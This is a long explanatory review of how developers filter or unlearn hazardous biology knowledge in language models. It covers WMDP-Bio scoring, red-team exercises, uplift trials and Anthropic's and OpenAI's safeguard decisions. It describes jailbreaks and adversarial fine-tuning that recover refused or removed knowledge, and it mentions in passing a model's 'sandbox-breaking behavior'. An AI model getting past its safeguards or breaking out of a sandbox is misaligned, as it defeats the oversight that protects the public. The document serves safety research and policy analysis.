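# Filtering and removing hazardous biological knowledge from language models: the red-team findings behind it and the evidence for it

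## How a model learns hazardous biology, and where that knowledge can be taken out

Large language models learn from large collections of text that include a good deal of published microbiology, some of which would help someone make a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies group this danger with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. They usually discuss a model's risk in terms of *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Developers have typically trained models to decline dangerous requests, but tests of uplift have since led several of them to ask whether a model should have the relevant knowledge at all.

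Two methods can produce a model that does not show hazardous biological knowledge. *Pretraining data filtering* removes selected text from the training data before the model trains on it. *Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. The difference between them depends on how a model learns this knowledge.

### From text to weights

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights* (also called parameters), a long list of numbers that starts out random. *Pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, adjusts them. The training software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position the model gives each possible next token a probability. The software compares these probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and moves every weight a very small distance in whichever direction would have made that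 token likelier. Over the whole collection this amounts to minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. Nothing in the procedure mentions facts. But a model cannot give a high probability to the last word of "the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" unless its weights somehow carry the association, and the process that puts capital cities into the weights puts the properties of viruses there too.

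For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The project was a collaboration between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Although these models are small, a single training run took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

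A model stores each fact across many weights that also help store other facts, which is a large part of why deleting a fact after training is hard. However, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes only from a small subset of training documents, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness requires no particular facts and so can survive the removal of rude text. This hypothesis would explain why filtering worked in their biology experiments when other groups' attempts to filter toxic text had sometimes made models easier to attack. If it is correct, hazardous biology is well suited to filtering.

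### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

*Post-training* is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, including its refusals. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, or reward the responses that people prefer, which makes similar responses more likely. A model that would have continued any text now answers questions politely and declines some of them.

Refusal training deletes little of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 result by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so a little more training can bring the old capability back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a simple demonstration in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They asked Yi-34B, an openly available chat model, one question on biology and one on computer security, both worded so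 that the model declined to answer. An automated search for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, then drew out answers in fewer than 50 steps. Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the model had the answers while it was refusing to give them.

Getting past a model's refusals yields nothing useful if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI argues in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post, which summarises the joint work, that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because training has hidden it, and researchers mostly tell the two apart by measuring how much effort it takes to recover the right answer.

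### Where a developer can act

A developer can filter the training text, alter the finished weights, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and screen what goes in and out of the model. Classifiers, which are separate programs, do this screening by reading what users type and what the model replies, and blocking what looks dangerous. All four safeguards can work together as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people can reach the model only through an interface the developer runs.

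Safeguards are easier to remove from an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone running the model on private hardware has no reason to run the classifiers as well. Refusals are built into the weights, but that person can train the weights further. Training a released model to restore or add a harmful capability is *adversarial fine-tuning*, and the amount of such modification that a safeguard survives is its *tamper resistance*. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. Unlearning also changes the weights and can be undone in the same way. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered what their own unlearning method had removed. A model trained on filtered data has a gap where the knowledge would have been, as does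 every downloaded copy.

Li and colleagues nevertheless preferred unlearning in 2024, arguing that an adversary can put filtered information back by fine-tuning. They had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step, even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Unlearning also spares these companies the new pretraining run that a new filter would require. Their objection to filtering is correct for open weights too, but there it applies to every safeguard, so what matters is how difficult the attack is. An attacker can defeat a refusal by drawing out knowledge the model already has, but defeating a filter requires text that supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good text may become the main obstacle, though they concede that nobody yet understands how the effort of assembling it relates to the capability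 gained.

In conditional training, developers mark doubtful documents with special labels instead of filtering them out. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report on experiments at Anthropic, that a model trained this way still learns the harmful content and that a jailbreak may bring it out.

Chess openings illustrate the two main methods, filtering and unlearning. Suppose a developer wants a model that has no knowledge of openings but is still useful to chess players. To filter, the developer removes documents about openings from the training data and trains a model from scratch, so it never learns the Sicilian Defence. To unlearn, the developer takes a model that has already learned the Sicilian and trains it a little further on opening manuals in a way that disrupts its processing of them, while using other text,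 such as endgame studies and newspaper articles, to preserve its other knowledge. In both cases, openings are the *forget domain*, the knowledge the method tries to remove, and endgames, the rules and everything unrelated to chess are the *retain domain*, the knowledge it tries to keep.

Removal is difficult when wanted and unwanted knowledge appear together. If the aim is to remove knowledge of the Sicilian, a chess opening, a champion's biography may discuss it in only one chapter. Dropping the book removes the other chapters too, while keeping it leaves some knowledge of the Sicilian in the model. The drop in wanted knowledge that comes from removing unwanted knowledge is called *collateral loss*. Many topics in biology are hard to classify as wanted or unwanted because they involve *dual-use knowledge*, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For instance, gene therapy depends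 on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues still put research on viral vectors in the forget domain because they judged that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm, though someone studying gene therapy might well disagree.

### WMDP-Bio, the usual test

Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so most researchers check whether either method has worked with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it with a consortium of academics and consultants that included biosecurity specialists from SecureBio. They spent over $200,000 on its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The 1,273 biology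 questions, called *WMDP-Bio*, cover virology, the history of biological weapons, the engineering of viruses and ways people might gain access to dangerous materials. The rest cover cybersecurity and chemistry.

Every question has four options, labelled A to D, so random guessing scores 25%. The scoring software shows the model the question and options, then takes the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In the original tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7%, Yi-34B scored 75.3%, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 82.2%.

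Li and colleagues sort biology into three levels of hazard: general science; expert material that leads towards, borders on or forms a component of directly dangerous knowledge; and directly dangerous instructions. The WMDP-Bio questions draw on the middle level. They test *proxy knowledge*, less dangerous knowledge that researchers measure in place of knowledge too dangerous to test openly. Researchers hope that a method which removes the middle level will also remove most of the top one. Two further experts screened each biology question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls.

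There is some direct evidence that scores on the public questions track a model's hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were screened out as too sensitive to publish, and used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only two models and both sets of questions came from the same process in the same format.

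The larger gap is between knowing facts and being able to use them. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real assistance may depend on interpreting images and operating tools, which a written quiz does not test. A more sceptical objection is that equipment and materials are the real constraint, so knowledge hardly matters. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that constraint, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round it. Neither the objection nor the reply is based on measurements.

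WMDP-Bio comes with a collection of papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical research. The forget set holds 24,453 papers, including those the question writers worked from, and the retain set holds 66,360 papers on general biology, chosen to avoid the topics of the questions. Li and colleagues did not use the biology retain set in their own unlearning. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because unlearning went better when the text to be kept was very unlike the text to be forgotten. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses the WMDP papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Because the forget set includes the papers behind the questions, a filter trained on it is trained to recognize those papers, and its success on WMDP-Bio may overstate how well it would catch other kinds of hazardous text.

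### Guessing the answer without the question

Another flaw in the questions is that the longest answer is often the correct one. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking it scores 46% without any knowledge of biology, and they made two changes to correct for this.

The first removes questions that a model can guess from the options. Three language models, given the four answers without the question, still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. Removing those left 868 questions, the *robust* subset. This probably removes a few too many, because a model may pick the right option by recognizing that it is the only true statement among the four.

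The second repair hides the options. The prompt contains only the question, and the software works out how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, corrected for length:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(a_k \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

Here q is the question and a_1 to a_n are the tokens of one answer. The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice, so guessing still scores 25%, but the model cannot compare the options with one another. This *cloze* version has 1,076 questions, because it leaves out 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

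The repairs lower every score, as the results of O'Brien and colleagues for their own unfiltered model and four public ones show:

| Model | All questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model of O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

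Gemma-3 beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full set but only matches it on the cloze version. However, a low cloze score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the format is harder. A model that would pick the right answer from a list may assign it a low probability when given only the question.

Since guessing earns 25%, raw accuracy is a poor guide to how much knowledge a filter has removed. Chen and colleagues therefore use what amounts to a *chance-corrected score*:

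$$S = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - 0.25}$$

where each a is the accuracy of a model, and the two models differ only in whether their training text passed through the filter. A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. On harmful questions a developer wants S near 0. On ordinary science questions with four options the same formula applies, and there the developer wants it near 1.

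When the unfiltered model scores not far above 25%, the denominator is small, so an error of a point or two in either accuracy changes S a lot. The 0.25 baseline may also be too low for the full WMDP-Bio. A model that knew no virology but had learned to favour long answers would score well above 25%, and the formula would count the excess as knowledge that the filter had failed to remove.

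## What expert red teams and uplift trials found

WMDP-Bio measures how well a model answers questions, which is a poor guide to how much further a person would get with the model's help. Researchers have studied the effect of that help in two ways. In a *red-team exercise*, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good it is. In an *uplift trial*, researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. A red team can show what a model can produce, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of that a determined person would have found by searching.

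### Early red-teaming and the first comparisons

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early exercise by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. The experts used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring, and they learned to jailbreak the model. Together with Anthropic, they defined dangerous help in terms of which information matters, how someone would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. By this standard, a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information.

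The model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers. These were infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied but frequent in some, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise could not. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought the risks might become real within two or three years.

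That conclusion compares the model with the internet, but the exercise had no group working with the internet alone. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Anthropic also kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the experts' grading. The exercise is reasonable evidence that a 2023 model could give expert-level answers on some dangerous topics. Its evidence on uplift is the considered opinion of people who had spent a long time with the model.

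The policy research organisation RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile non-state groups and plan a biological attack under practical constraints. It randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023, and experts scored each team's plan. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by such groups. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results, because the exercise tested only the ability to write a plan.

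In the same month OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with individuals instead of teams. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported on 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet and the other half the internet alone, with 25 people in each of the four conditions. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answers dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version.

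Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a particular weapon. Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. One expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, among other things, without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores. An answer that missed an early step earned nothing for the more advanced steps in that part of the task.

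With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. Participants with GPT-4 did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. On two of the five tasks, students with the model did about as well as experts without it. None of the gains was statistically significant. OpenAI used a stricter threshold than usual because comparing groups on many measures tends to produce some false positives. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

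OpenAI described its result as "at most a mild uplift", but with 25 people per condition, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. OpenAI argued that ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to this purpose because they guard against false alarms, while a company that wants early warning of a dangerous model has more to fear from missing a real danger. The students' smaller gain may partly reflect the version of GPT-4 they had, since about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The completeness scores may also favor people who used the model, because a model writes out relevant details at length, while a person with a search engine may find the same details and not record them.

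OpenAI's participants also found step-by-step protocols and troubleshooting advice online more easily than the company had expected. OpenAI took this as a sign that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is more likely to hold an attacker back than a lack of information. The trial could not test that idea because it involved no laboratory work.

### Safety Level 3 and the trial of Claude Opus 4

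OpenAI said that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. Anthropic had to set thresholds for such gains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities. In 2025 the policy graded safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model required ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. ASL-4 covered help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic measured the help a model gave against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

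Anthropic used two types of test. A *rule-out* test is relatively easy, so a model that does badly on it is clearly below the level in question. A *rule-in* test is harder and usually involves an uplift trial with people, and only good results on it would establish that a model has reached the level. A model can therefore do too well on rule-out tests for Anthropic to call it safe, even if no rule-in test has shown that it is dangerous.

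Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released before the Claude 4 models, gave novices some uplift in a small controlled study. Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that even the best plan by a participant who had the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, and that the experts who put questions to the model disagreed about how much it had improved.

The next trial showed a larger effect, though it still had few participants. Anthropic published it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document that reports its tests of the new models. Groups of 8 to 10 participants, recruited through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with research tools and without its safeguards. The consultancy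 Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

The internet-only group scored 25% on average, with a margin of 13 points either way. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Dividing by the internet-only score gives the uplift:

$$U = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score with the internet only}}$$

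Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53x for Opus 4 and 1.70x for Sonnet 4. Deloitte rescored the earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its updated rubric and found an uplift of 1.53x. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that a U of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a U of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's U of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. The margins of error support this caution. If the internet-only average were really 13 points higher and the Opus 4 average 13 points lower, U would be about 1.3. If the errors were reversed, it would be about 6.3. Both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once, but a trial this small cannot show with any confidence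 whether U is above or below 2.8.

The upper limit raises a different problem. When the internet-only group scores 25%, U cannot exceed 4, even if everyone with the model writes a perfect plan. With that baseline, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could hardly have produced a ratio of 5.

A more basic question is what a better plan is worth. Suppose an attack needs n steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step, given that the earlier ones have worked, succeeds with probability p_1, p_2 and so on, then the whole attempt succeeds with probability

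$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Raising the chance of success at one step by a factor of 2.5 raises P by the same factor. But if a later step takes years of bench practice, so that someone's chance of completing it is one in ten thousand, P is still tiny. A planning exercise measures how well people can write the steps down, and even a very good plan may leave the hardest p unchanged. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where materials, persistence and hands-on skill also matter. It estimated the real effect with a probabilistic model and said it did not know how well uplift in a trial carries over to the real world.

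The planning trial was one of several tests that informed the decision. The rest produced mixed results:

| Test | Limits | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans, score relative to the internet-only group | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
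| Long virology task 2, done by the model alone | Same as task 1 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

In the long virology tasks, the model designed a workflow and laboratory protocols using software tools. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of the two tasks. The tasks tested only the model's written work, and no person followed the protocols.

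Scores on the question sets are harder to interpret. Human graders scored the 33 bioweapons questions, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio wrote and which includes images, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the same pattern across public biology benchmarks. Most models scored below human experts in early 2023, and within a few years models had near-perfect scores on most of the tests. Epoch AI treats the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception because models still had room to improve on it, even though they had passed the experts.

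Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat. As with WMDP-Bio, though, a high score is much less informative than a low one. A model that answers correctly may still not help a novice, who may not know which question to ask or have an expert's judgement to apply to the answer.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but still performed poorly in other key parts and made errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 with the lighter ASL-2 ones. *Frontier Red Team* describes the decision on Opus 4 as precautionary, because Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background. Its tests had shown that people write better plans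 with Opus 4 and that the model gives fuller answers on some weapons topics, but not that a novice could make a weapon with it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, a model counts as High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in biology, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did so as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

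Few companies were running trials with people. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers published that July by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It lists "None" for OpenAI despite the GPT-4 trial, presumably because it counts only recent models.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Evidence was missing on whether language models help people do better at practical laboratory work. Earlier studies of such work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been very short. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question with 153 volunteers from the Boston area in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had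 been in which group.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models before learning which group they were in, and had no instruction after that. The researchers gave them the goal of each task but no protocol, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

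The tasks modelled *reverse genetics*, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless viral vector of the kind used in gene therapy. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then tried to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, which form the core of the procedure. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

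Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it. Only nine people succeeded in total, so one more or one fewer success in either group would have changed the ratio considerably.

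The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the designers expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

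There were some signs of a smaller effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, and the researchers' main analysis used the full group. The model group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner.

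After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this type about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that language models help at all is about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.3. A combined analysis makes better use of a few successes than five separate tests do, but researchers can more easily adjust it to the data when they choose it afterwards. Hong and colleagues tried several versions and got similar overall estimates.

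They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the model group had got that far. The estimated probability that language models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. In a real attempt with no eight-week limit, this extra progress might lead more people to finish, but the trial was too short to test that.

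The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for step-by-step procedures such as cell culture, but often gave wrong answers when DNA assembly required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

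Novices may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells by eye is an important part of the work. However, heavier users did no better than lighter users in cell culture. Four hours of training may have been too little, and people with more experience using language models might have gained more.

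Claude Opus 4 was among the models available from the first day of this trial, and it was also used in Anthropic's planning trial. In the planning trial, people who used it scored about two and a half times as high as those with the internet alone. In the laboratory, people who could choose among Opus 4 and competing models completed the core sequence no more often than people without them. The first result compares average marks and the second compares success rates, and the participants and tasks also differed. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if better plans make less difference once the work depends on laboratory skill.

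The laboratory trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to complete a project from start to finish. These omissions would make success easier in the trial than outside it, although a model might also help with some of the missing parts, such as finding suppliers. Hong and colleagues caution against using their estimate as a worst case, since models, specialised biology software and people's skill with both have kept improving.

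### CB-1, CB-2 and the models of 2026

Anthropic's newer policy has two thresholds specific to chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, *CB-1* is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, such weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This is close to the old ASL-3 definition and covers weapons that already exist. *CB-2* concerns the development of novel weapons, which is beyond most experts as well as novices.

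Anthropic's judgement on CB-1 became firmer during 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect that February. According to *RSP Evaluations*, notes on that model's system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could provide specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. By September, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model has CB-1 capabilities, without the "could not rule out" wording of 2025. Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less powerful model, as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same safeguards as Claude Opus 5.

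These expert judgements that a model has the capability draw on many tests, but they are not observations of a novice making a weapon with it. Hong and colleagues' results do not settle the question, because the models in their trial were about a year older than Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic at first had little evidence about how much its models help experts. In 2025 one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning Opus 4 about designing novel threats, and found that it helped in at least one place but was no better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By November the company was testing this type of help with people. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card lists a virology uplift trial for ASL-4, along with red-teaming by an expert and by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models.

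The definition of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, changed as the models improved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover a model that could "significantly help" relevant threat actors, and it now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic listed the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026), where it also acknowledged that its models may already give significant uplift to such actors but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

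Under the old wording, that acknowledgement would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that the models fell short. There is a reasonable case for the new wording if, as Anthropic holds, a shortage of rare expert talent limits the development of novel weapons. A model that can replace that talent would then be far more dangerous than one that saves an expert some time. But the new wording also allows models to give experts a good deal of help short of replacing them, and rewriting a limit as its models approach it gives people reason to suspect that the company would have moved the limit anyway.

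In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out that this finding depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8. Trials with experts take time and money, as OpenAI found in 2024, and Anthropic released a successor only about two months after Mythos 5.1.

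That successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and did not trigger CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of an exercise in which experts used the model on two research scenarios, one about *bacteriophages* (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Sixteen people took part in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

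These figures are the graders' and participants' estimates, not measurements against a team working without the model, and people tend to be poor judges of how long a task would have taken them otherwise. Hong and colleagues' participants also changed their opinions of the models' usefulness over eight weeks. The exercise did produce some evidence of the model's limits, as no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging whether an idea was new and which technical details mattered.

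Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved, while Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass them to the less capable Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer of these blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before. Both groups therefore use a model with the same biological knowledge, and the classifiers account for most of the difference in what each can get from it.

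Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he could not tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and someone may eventually find a way around the failures of judgement that hold the models back. He doubted that exercises like this one would give advance warning of that.

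## What the developers said and did in response

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities after training it, but they have to filter its training text before training. A worrying test result can therefore lead a company to filter the text for its next model. For the model it has just tested, the company can only add safeguards, restrict access, or try unlearning.

The dates and the developers' stated reasons clearly link test results to the public research on filtering in 2025. The link is much weaker for commercial models. OpenAI was removing text about CBRN weapons before it treated any model as highly capable in biology, and the companies do not cite a particular test result in their published reasons for filtering.

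### OpenAI's filters, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI's main concern about pretraining text seems to have been pornography. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used classifiers and a list of words to find and remove erotic documents. To stop GPT-4 from giving dangerous advice, OpenAI relied mainly on post-training, including rewards for refusing harmful requests.

By the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI was also filtering out text about weapons. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024) reports that it used classifiers to remove text that could contribute to harmful content or to "information hazards", meaning information that could cause harm if it spread. The examples given are child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI described the filter as an additional layer of defence and said it does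 most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on nuance and context.

OpenAI did not connect this filter with any test of uplift, and it chose the filter too early to be responding to its later findings. Outside testers were using early versions of GPT-4o by March 2024, so OpenAI must have chosen the filter before then. Its trial of GPT-4, which found at most a mild uplift, had come out only weeks earlier, and it did not treat a model as High in biology until July 2025. OpenAI was clearly worried enough about biological weapons in early 2024 to run the trial, and that general worry may well explain the filter. But the company listed CBRN alongside hateful content and violence, which looks more like an extension of its ordinary content rules than a response to a red-team finding.

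OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company said it had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters "to improve the safety of the model", focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also warned that it would be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access if a determined attacker fine-tuned the models to get past their refusals.

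OpenAI did not give this as its reason for the filter, but it is a good reason to think that a filter matters more for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than a month after designating ChatGPT agent as High. That designation may have influenced the decision to use the filter again, but it cannot have influenced the filter's design, which was at least a year old. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below High even after fine-tuning it to be more dangerous, so the filter was not a response to tests showing that the model was dangerous.

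### Two research projects in August 2025

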